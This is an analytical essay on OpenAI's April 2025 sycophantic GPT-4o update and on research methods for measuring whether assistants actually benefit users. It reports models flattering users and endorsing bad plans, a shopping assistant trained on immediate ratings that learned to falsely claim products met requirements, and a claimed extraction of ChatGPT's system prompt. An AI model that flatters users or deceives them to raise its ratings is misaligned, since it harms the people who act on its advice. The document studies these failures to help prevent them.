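Whatever the retention figures are, a person who reads answer A can see within a minute that it ignores the cost of drivers. Meta required its social chatbots to pass automated safety checks and a *red-team* review, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, before deployment. Li and colleagues likewise say that launch decisions for their assistant should rest on human review as well as randomized experiments.

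Review takes skilled people's time and delays good changes. Reviewers also make mistakes. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, so the experts who proposed them were usually wrong. That is a good reason not to let reviewers overrule a test on how many people will return. It is weaker evidence that reviewers can't spot bad advice, because they can judge advice by reading it.

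A company is better off deciding who can block a launch, and on what grounds, before it sees the test results. If managers can set aside a reviewer's doubts because users liked the new version, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 ChatGPT update, the review offers little protection against flaws that users like.

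## Why did OpenAI launch a flattering model in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI had an update ready for GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried it in an A/B test liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it behaved oddly. OpenAI launched it, then began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained the mistake twice that week, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in its account of May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later added details that neither account mentions, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. These sources agree on most of the story but differ on a few points that affect the explanation.

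### How the update passed its tests

Engineers made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company chose the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and tried them on some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

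OpenAI doesn't mention the name HH or the return visits, but its account is consistent with this. The company's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. This was controversial, and some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. A spokesperson defended it to the Times, saying that returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to", but people also come back when the last answer didn't work.

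Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what staff call a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because its replies pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes these doubts as vaguer. It says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, though some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The two accounts could both be true if testers discussed flattery with each other but reported only a general unease in their formal feedback. The difference affects how we judge the decision, because if the employees' account is accurate, the people in charge overrode a specific diagnosis that turned out to be right,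 rather than a hunch.

OpenAI had no measurement to support the testers because its launch process didn't include a sycophancy test. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work hadn't yet become part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to the Times. OpenAI did have safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users rather than flattery of ordinary ones.

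OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against its testers' impressions. It says it launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, and that this was the wrong decision. None of these accounts identifies who made it.

### The rollout and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. Over the weekend, users posted examples of absurd praise from ChatGPT. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

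By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it started returning all users to an earlier version, which took around 24 hours.

The original system prompt may have contributed to the flattery. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt and said it included an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe" and tone (Fortune, 2025). However, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, notes that system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does.

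Users liked HH in a test and ridiculed it in public soon afterwards. OpenAI gave no figures from the test in either of its accounts, so any explanation of the difference involves some guesswork. The test combined the reactions of everyone who had the model, many of whom probably asked ordinary questions and got a compliment or two. The complaints came from the most vocal users, some of whom were trying to provoke the worst answers they could. They could also see each other's conversations, and a compliment on your business plan is less pleasing once you know that the model compliments bad plans too.

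### What OpenAI had rewarded

OpenAI first blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

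The internal investigation, as described to the Times, fits this explanation. Teams examined what went into HH and found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but together they could still encourage flattery. Suppose, with invented figures, that the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward and the change to memory each shift the score 0.12 toward the flattering answer. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.08, but with both it trails by 0.04, and training starts to favor flattery. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, but not for sycophancy.

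GPT-4o's training used other user feedback besides thumbs ratings. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal story based on interviews with people who had worked on the model. According to the story, ChatGPT showed users two answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on what it learned from their picks. Staff called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". OpenAI's two accounts of the April update mention side-by-side picks only as a measure in A/B tests.

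Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis, users of the site, formerly called Chatbot Arena, favored agreeable answers, so a high ranking there may partly reflect agreeableness.

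Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but after GPT-4o's success with users, engineers kept using them in later updates. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that this significantly increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day. One person who had worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. The article gives no figure for the increase, and outsiders can't tell how well OpenAI had ruled out other causes. GPT-4o could also handle images and sound, which may have attracted people regardless of any flattery.

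The Journal's reporters say the shift to user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. That seems likely, given what experiments show about training on people's choices. But nobody has published a comparison between HH and the same model trained without LUPO, so any estimate of how much LUPO contributed to HH's sycophancy is an inference.

### The restored version

The version OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, had come out in late March. OpenAI described its behavior as "more balanced", which was true compared with HH, but GG was also too flattering. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune during the rollback, also attributed the problem to a series of updates. According to a later Wall Street Journal story, republished by To Vima,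 the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

OpenAI could have restored a version older than GG, but GG was better at math, science and coding, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. This was another trade-off between flattery and something else users valued, and this time OpenAI already knew about the flattery.

OpenAI had warning signs before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI had a team that investigated conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but the company wasn't yet searching for signs of psychological distress, so it couldn't see how common these conversations were.

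The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how much any one version contributed. OpenAI and others say it isn't clear how often a chatbot causes such crises, since some of these people might have become ill anyway.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised changes to its training, tests and launch decisions. The table compares the main promises with what has become public since.

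| Promise | What is known since |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025, but doesn't appear to have published comparable ones for its 2026 models |
| Steer training away from sycophancy | OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5 |
| Let concerns about personality and other behavior block a launch, even when A/B results are good | Hard to check, because outsiders rarely hear about launches that didn't happen |
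| Give long-term satisfaction more weight than short-term feedback | OpenAI says it adjusted training so that user feedback didn't become too powerful |
| Announce even small updates and explain their known limitations | OpenAI has announced later updates with test results |
| Give users a choice of personalities | Users can choose styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" |
| Let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch | Unclear |

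The best evidence of progress is from GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI tested both models on messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out flattery. On a scale where lower is better, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

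These are large improvements, but the company measured them itself and called the A/B figures preliminary. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it calculates the score, or whether it used the same score in training and in the test. If it did, GPT-5 may still flatter in ways the score misses. The comparison leaves out HH, the model that prompted the new test, so we can't tell whether the test would have detected HH's flattery.

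OpenAI has since extended its tests to related problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that cut unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers mental health, hallucinations and deception of users, but its chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment have no heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. That would keep its promise to test, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the improvement had lasted.

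Users disagree about whether ChatGPT has become less flattering. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some say it flatters as much as ever, but the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Neither five informal tests nor complaints from people who have noticed flattery can settle the question.

The promise about announcements is easier to check. OpenAI gave no advance notice of the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a full safety report on an October update to existing models. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes the public launch in May of a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI said the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations where users had flagged factual errors. The company used complaints to find answers worth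 checking and judged the model by its accuracy, which is safer than rewarding a model directly for avoiding complaints.

The same model also avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice, which should reduce one kind of prompt to keep chatting. But it uses more of the information ChatGPT has about each user. That could make its advice more useful or, as the experiments with user profiles suggest, make the model more likely to agree with the user.

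### Pressure to grow at the end of 2025

OpenAI uses color codes for urgent problems. It declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in spring 2025, according to the Journal story that Low reposted. In October it declared another over growth.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the October announcement, citing four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. Turley told all staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo with several goals, including increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Since hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every day, a 5% increase meant at least ten million more.

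OpenAI could meet such a goal without flattery by making ChatGPT faster or more reliable, and its head of products, Fidji Simo, also wanted both. But a team with ten weeks to raise daily use has a reason to prefer changes that bring people back quickly, and little time to find out whether those people are better off.

Altman followed with a "code red" on December 1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had also declared code reds before to focus staff on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

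Altman also wrote in his memo that he wanted to improve the model through "better use of user signals", a phrase quoted by Schechner and colleagues. In the fuller text that Low reposted, his example was that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena, which also measures immediate approval. Without that example, the phrase could have meant using feedback more carefully, such as by looking for signs that an answer worked.

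The Journal reports that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now gain from the rest. OpenAI told the paper that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming overly agreeable. GPT-5's scores give that claim some support. But executives released the next model, GPT-5.2, that month, overruling employees who had asked for more time to improve it. The Journal doesn't connect that disagreement with flattery.

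### Three explanations

People have blamed the April launch on a missing test, a badly weighted reward and an incentive to grow. These explanations are compatible, but they account for different facts.

| What happened | Missing test | Badly weighted reward | Incentive to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH flattered users more than GG did | No | Yes | Only if it influenced the choice of rewards |
| HH did well before launch | Yes, in the offline evaluations | Yes, in the A/B test, which measured the same approval that training had rewarded | No |
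| OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts | Partly, because they had no figures to support them | No | Yes, if managers wanted the extra return visits |
| GG was also too flattering | Partly, because nobody was measuring it | Only if earlier user feedback, such as LUPO, had a similar effect | Only if it influenced the choice of rewards |
| OpenAI restored GG despite its flattery | No | No | Partly, though the reported reason was GG's skill at math, science and coding |
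| OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less | Yes, once it had a way to measure flattery | Yes, as a correction | No, unless flattery had become bad for business |
| Leaders pressed for more daily users in October | No | No | Yes |

The badly weighted reward is the best-supported explanation for why HH flattered people. OpenAI and its employees both describe it, and it fits what researchers have found about training on approval. But the thumbs reward can't explain all of the flattery, because OpenAI says it was new in April and GG was already too flattering in March. LUPO was older, so it could explain the earlier flattery.

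OpenAI had no test for flattery, which explains why nothing in its numbers counted against the launch. OpenAI and the Times both treat the missing test as a central failure, and employees told the Times that the company's main lesson was that it urgently needed such tests. They would have helped, but OpenAI would still have had to decide how much flattery to accept in exchange for more return visits. It knew GG was too flattering when it restored that version, and it kept GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model until August.

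The evidence for the growth incentive in April is more circumstantial. Families suing OpenAI accuse it of putting engagement ahead of safety, but none of the employees these reporters quote says that anyone launched HH to increase use. The October and December memos came later, under growing pressure from Google, so they can't show what managers wanted in April. The reporting does show that return visits already mattered a great deal by then, and that engineers kept using LUPO after some colleagues had warned against relying on it too much.

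It's also hard to separate a wish to grow from an honest mistake. A manager who wanted more users would have launched HH, and so would one who believed that people return to an assistant because it helps them. GPT-5 is a better test of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI made it less flattering at the risk of losing users, which counts against the idea that growth always came first. But when users complained that GPT-5 was cold, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and by October it was treating slow growth as an emergency.

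The incentive to grow could have affected the launch even if it didn't cause the flattery, because it made good A/B results welcome and doubts about them inconvenient. If the Times's sources are right about the Slack channel, the Model Behavior team checked by hand what the missing test would have checked, and reached the right answer before the launch.

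## How can a team measure benefit and not just approval?

OpenAI's testers disliked HH but had no figures to weigh against its good A/B results. A team that wants to measure benefit can ask users what they want in general, ask them about an answer after they have acted on it, have experts or automated tests judge the answers, or track what happens to people who use the answers. All of these take more work than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

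### Asking people what they want

A team can ask users about their priorities before showing them any answers that might flatter them. This helps only if those priorities are related to what users later reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, by Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu, examines this using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants in the study first rated how much it mattered to them that an AI was factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100, which produced 29,347 scored answers from 21 models.

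Most people want every quality, with helpfulness averaging 90 out of 100 and factuality 89, so the researchers looked at which qualities each person ranked above the others. They then checked whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more, and found that the result depended on how the researchers measured the quality.

| How the researchers measured a quality | Example for factuality | Link with stated priorities |
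|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Twelve features, weighted by how well they predicted people's impressions | A mix of length, formatting, refusals and so on | 0.33 |
| Other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer | How factual they found that model's answers | 0.85 |

A link of zero means people who gave the quality a high priority rewarded it no more than anyone else did. The difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically reliable, but the middle row isn't clearly different from either.

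The zero is weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because counting numbers and capitalized words is a poor way to measure factuality. The count had almost no connection with how factual the participants themselves found an answer, so someone could consistently care about facts without preferring answers with a higher count. A single rating of importance also can't show how preferences vary with the request. Length, for example, mattered more when people wrote longer prompts or discussed controversial topics.

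The 0.85 also needs some caution, because it averages many people's impressions, which removes noise, and because models that seemed factual usually seemed helpful and creative as well. After the researchers removed this general impression of quality, a smaller link of 0.29 remained. When they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, the link disappeared. So people seem to have at least some insight into their own preferences, though the study can't show how much.

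A user's impression that an answer is factual can be wrong. Participants judged longer answers to be more factual, whether or not they were. The user with the lunch plan could rank facts above everything else and still give answer A full marks for them.

Stated priorities also did little to predict which answers a particular person would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model that still treated everyone alike raised it by 1.11 points. People differ in lasting ways, especially in how long they like answers to be, but six conversations are too few to learn one person's tastes. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the PRISM participants two years later, also found that training on a person's own preferences added little to training on everyone's.

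The 0.13-point gain came from people's own written comments on earlier answers, and the importance ratings brought no detectable gain. This favors concrete questions over abstract ones. A team will probably learn more by asking "Should the assistant tell you about a serious mistake in your plan, even if you only asked about the menu?" than by offering a slider labelled "honesty".

People can be wrong about their own preferences, even fairly concrete ones. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 office workers pairs of invented emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI help them answer. Across 750 choices, people wanted help with emails that took effort to write, and urgency made no overall difference. Yet when asked what mattered to them, they ranked urgency first. A rule based on their stated rankings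 predicted 57.7% of the choices, and one based on their behavior predicted 61.3%.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which seems too strong. On a scale where 1 is most important, urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so people ranked them almost equally. The stated-preference rule turned that near tie into weights of 40% and 30%. The behavioral rule also had an advantage, because its weights came from the same experiment's choices. Still, giving all four factors equal weight predicted 58.9%, so the weights based on people's stated preferences did no better than equal weights.

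In a well-worded survey about the lunch plan, users would probably favor answer B. But the team would learn only that users want to hear about serious mistakes, and somebody would still have to find the mistake. Survey results can also favor views that people don't want contradicted, as when following Twitter users' stated wishes removed their opponents' tweets.

### Asking again later

A delayed rating can reflect some of what the user learns from events after the conversation. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to collect such ratings during ordinary use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation was about a topic such as shopping, travel or homework, BITE prompted the user to rate it. It then monitored the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic with much of the same wording, such as a booking confirmation.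 When one appeared, BITE showed the user the old conversation and prompted them to rate it again.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 of their conversations, and they rated 71 of those a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
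| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Almost every measure became less favorable, but only the change in trust was statistically significant, and only narrowly. In interviews, participants gave sensible reasons for changing their minds. One had followed a recipe and needed YouTube to make sense of it. Another had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer existed. Others raised their ratings after checking, including one who read several papers and decided that the answer was more accurate than it had first seemed.

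The study had eight participants, and homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, so it mainly shows that the method can work. An email about a trip doesn't prove that anyone took the assistant's advice. Ratings that start high also have more room to fall than to rise, and being asked twice may make people more critical. One participant said the repeated questions had made them notice how often the assistant affirmed them. A team could check for this by asking a random group to rate the answers again before they could act on them. If that group's ratings fell just as much, experience wouldn't explain the drop.

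People can also judge good advice unfairly when bad luck spoiled the result, because once they know the outcome they tend to think they could have predicted it. It would help to ask separately how things went and whether the assistant left out anything it could have known. If the lunch business failed because of a flood, the two answers would differ. With the drivers, both would count against answer A.

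The timing of the second rating matters at least as much. After 44 hours, the user with the lunch plan may have handed in their notice and feel wonderful, so the second rating might be higher than the first. The team would have to ask after several months, but by then the user may have cancelled the subscription or stopped reading the company's emails. If the people the advice hurt most are the least likely to reply, the delayed ratings will make the advice look better than it was.

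BITE also needed a lot of data about its users to ask at the right moment. It kept their browsing history on their own computers and requested it only for the period between the conversation and the email, one event at a time. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as choosing which pages to share. A company could avoid most of the problem by letting users set their own reminders, such as a request to be asked again in three months.

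### Simulating hindsight

Training needs thousands of ratings, and few developers would wait months for them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the outcomes of advice instead of waiting for them. After the assistant gives advice, a simulated user makes a decision, another model works out what happens next, and an evaluator then rates the advice.

The method tries to stop the assistant from improving its score by improving the user's mood. If *U* is how well things go for the user, the two kinds of rating are roughly:

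immediate rating = expected *U*, given what the user believes after reading the answer

hindsight rating = expected *U*, given what the simulator knows

Suppose a successful lunch business is worth +10 to the user, a failed one −10, and staying in the job 0. After reading answer A, the user thinks the chance of success is 90%, so resigning looks worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A simulator that includes the facts about the drivers estimates the chance at 5%, which makes resigning worth −9, however much praise raises the user's estimate.

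Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shopping assistant that could see the features and prices of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on what the assistant said. The researchers trained one version on immediate ratings and another on simulated hindsight, using a language model as the evaluator in both cases. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but the customer's real benefit fell, because the assistant learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't.

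They then tried both versions on 200 people, who rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy and again after finding out whether the product met the requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second satisfaction rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
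| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A team that saw only the top row would have found no meaningful difference between the two, or would have slightly preferred the worse one. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a later rating can reveal harm that an immediate one misses. But the outcome in this experiment was unusually easy to check because it depended on facts like whether a television has 8K resolution, and a team can't look up whether a person should leave their job.

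The simulator may also overlook the same facts as the assistant. If it leaves out the drivers too and gives the business a 60% chance of success, resigning looks worth +2, and training will favor advice to resign. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant still gains nothing by exaggerating, since its words don't affect the simulator's estimate. This removes the incentive to deceive the user, but a user who follows the advice still goes broke.

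Two later papers extend the idea. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) simulates the longer-term effects of advice on society and uses them as feedback, though only as a proof of concept. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) trained a model on simulated interviews with psychiatric patients, and the gains held up when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the results. In tests designed to provoke unsafe behavior, training more than halved the rate at which the model underestimated how urgently patients needed care. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the improvement in every clinical category, but not its size or which cases one model would handle better than another. A team could therefore use simulated hindsight to train an assistant or to rank two versions, but would need real people to measure how much the change helped.

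### Experts

An expert can foresee consequences that the user does not. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters assessed answers to people seeking advice online about their well-being. The raters scored each answer on clarity, effectiveness, personalization, tone, whether it tried too hard to please, and whether they would want such advice again. They also ranked four unlabelled answers while imagining that the person followed the advice for the next few months.

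Separate scores are useful here because answer A deserves some high ones, which a single overall rating would blend with its low ones. An accountant might call it clear, warm and well fitted to the user, but still rank it last when asked to imagine the next few months.

Imagining an outcome isn't the same as observing one, though. The researchers also had to write their own questions because they found no established ones for everyday advice. An accountant can see that the plan loses money on every order but may not know how miserable the user is at work. Experts are also too expensive to hire for more than a small sample, and a random sample of an assistant's conversations would contain mostly recipes and spreadsheet formulas. The team would first have to pick out conversations about large decisions, which means a person or a model has to look through private messages.

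### Tests of sycophancy

Automated tests are cheaper and don't need real users' conversations. In a typical sycophancy test, researchers send a model thousands of prepared messages and count how often it agrees, flatters or backs down. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared several such tests with people's reactions to the same assistants. It tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with no instructions and with three different sets of instructions. The objective version told the model to put accuracy above agreement, the soft version told it to be supportive but let it disagree gently, and the hard version told it to agree even at the expense of the facts.

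| Result | Objective | No instructions | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Takes both sides' part in the same quarrel | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Gives the right answer after repeated objections | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |

For the third row, the researchers described each quarrel twice, once from each person's point of view, and counted how often the model told both people they weren't at fault. The soft and hard versions validated users equally often, so a team that measured only validation would have thought them similar. But after repeated objections, the soft version was right five times as often as the hard one. "Sycophancy" covers several habits, and a single score can hide large differences between them.

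The assistants ranked differently with real people. Two hundred participants each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest for both respect and satisfaction. Its respect score was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the hard version. In a separate study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Their emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between versions.

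The objective version did better on the tests but got lower ratings, and the writing scores showed no clear difference among the four versions. Naveed and Fain do not conclude that people prefer wrong answers, because they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and their instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to agree. People may have objected to how the objective version disagreed. The emails, complaining about headphones and a noisy neighbor, may also have been too easy to show a difference.

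Even a good sycophancy test could miss answer A. In one of the tests Naveed and Fain used, the user asks for feedback on the same piece of work twice, once neutrally and once after saying "I really like" it. If the second response is warmer, the model is adjusting its opinion to please the user. But an assistant that praised every lunch plan and never checked the costs would give the same response both times and pass. To catch such an assistant, the team has to plant a known mistake and see whether the assistant mentions it.

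To test assistants, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in which a user makes a claim, and labelled in advance whether the claim was false, disputed or impossible to verify. A model grades each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It counts agreement as a fault only if the claim called for correction, and gives an assistant no credit for contradicting a user who is right.

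### When graders disagree

The grader makes mistakes too. It matched the majority view of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples, which is good, but the remaining 8% matters when the fault is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant agrees inappropriately in 5% of replies and that the grader is wrong 8% of the time in either direction. It will then flag:

0.05 × 0.92 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 12.2%

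More than half of the flagged replies are fine. If a new version cuts the true rate to 3%, the flagged rate falls only to 10.5%. The drop still shows an improvement, but a team that takes 10.5% as the true rate will think the problem is more than three times as large as it is.

Graders can also disagree about which tactic a message uses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to use a particular tactic, such as flattery or emotional pressure, and had two other models try to identify it. Both detected the intended tactic in 76% of a sample of messages but agreed that it was the main one in only 23%. That evidence would be weak support for a claim that an assistant resists flattery but gives in to emotional pressure. Human graders would probably disagree too, since most messages that pressure someone do so in more than one way. A team is safer reporting the disagreements along with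 the score and sending disputed replies to a person who knows the subject.

A good test score may not predict fewer problems in real use. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests models on 37 behaviors, leaves to future research whether its scores match incident reports and complaints. A company that has both test scores and such reports for its own assistant could check this.

### Measuring decisions

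A sycophancy test describes what the assistant wrote, which may not match its effect on the reader. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions about matters such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Before making their final choice, some talked to an ordinary AI chatbot, some talked to one told to be more sycophantic, and others didn't use a chatbot.

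The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the usual measures. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet the choices of people who started on opposite sides moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chatbot. If the chatbot had pushed people further the way they were leaning, their choices would have moved apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result had expected. People who used the chatbot also did better on tasks with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

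This is probably because the chatbot flattered and informed people in the same reply. Making it more sycophantic weakened the effect, and people who used that version ended up about as far apart as those with no chatbot. So sycophancy influenced people, but useful information usually outweighed it.

This result should make a team hesitate to treat its sycophancy score as a measure of harm, but it doesn't show that flattery is safe. Most of the tasks were new to the participants, so they had no reason to be attached to their first idea, unlike someone who has dreamed about a lunch business for years. Where a task had no right answer, moving closer to other people's answers isn't necessarily an improvement.

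A team could easily borrow this design. It would give people a lunch plan that leaves out the drivers, ask whether they would invest, let a random half discuss it with the assistant, and pay everyone according to how the business would have done. Answer A would fail if people who read it invested more than those who had no assistant. A flattering answer that also mentioned the drivers might pass. The team would learn within days how the assistant affects such decisions, though people would be risking a few dollars of the team's money rather than their own jobs.

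### Following people for longer

Measuring decisions still doesn't show what happens to people afterwards. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers should measure an assistant's effects on people as they would a medical treatment's. They list questionnaires that psychologists have tested on large groups, covering loneliness, dependence, mental effort, confidence in one's own abilities and well-being. Some well-being questionnaires measure how satisfied people feel, which suits theories based on pleasure, while others measure purpose and personal growth, which is closer to a list of objective goods. By choosing a questionnaire, a team therefore partly chooses a theory of its users' interests, even if it doesn't mean to.

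To measure learning, a team would have to test people without the assistant. In Naveed and Fain's study, people improved an email with feedback in front of them, so their scores can't show whether they would write the next one better by themselves. Testing them a month later, without the assistant, could show that.

Long trials are expensive because the effects tend to be small, as the month-long trials of assistants found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about this many people:

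n = 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires 1,570 people in each of two groups to stay to the end. If 60% drop out, as happened in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the team has to recruit nearly 8,000. At $100 for each person who finishes, the most that Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid for two weeks, payments alone would come to more than $300,000. Dropout will also make the assistant look better than it is if the people it makes miserable leave first.

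Mitchell and colleagues add that people may talk to an assistant differently if they know researchers are reading their conversations, and that those who most object to being read won't sign up. A team could avoid questionnaires by estimating users' state of mind from what they write, but such estimates are often unreliable, and many users would find them more intrusive than being asked.

Even a randomized trial can't show why one lunch business failed, since the owner might have quit their job whatever the assistant wrote. Participants may also use a rival assistant, which makes the groups more alike and hides some of the effect. Almost none of them will be deciding whether to leave a job that month. To learn about answer A, a team would do better to recruit a few hundred people considering starting a business, give them different versions of the assistant, and ask a year later about their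 income, savings and regrets.

Outcomes and satisfaction can move in opposite directions, so both are worth collecting. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used records from a health-coaching assistant to estimate the effect of always consulting its tools rather than never consulting them. In two of four groups of users, objective results improved while satisfaction fell. In another group, both got worse. An average over all four groups would have hidden these differences. The results are estimates from past records, not findings from an experiment.

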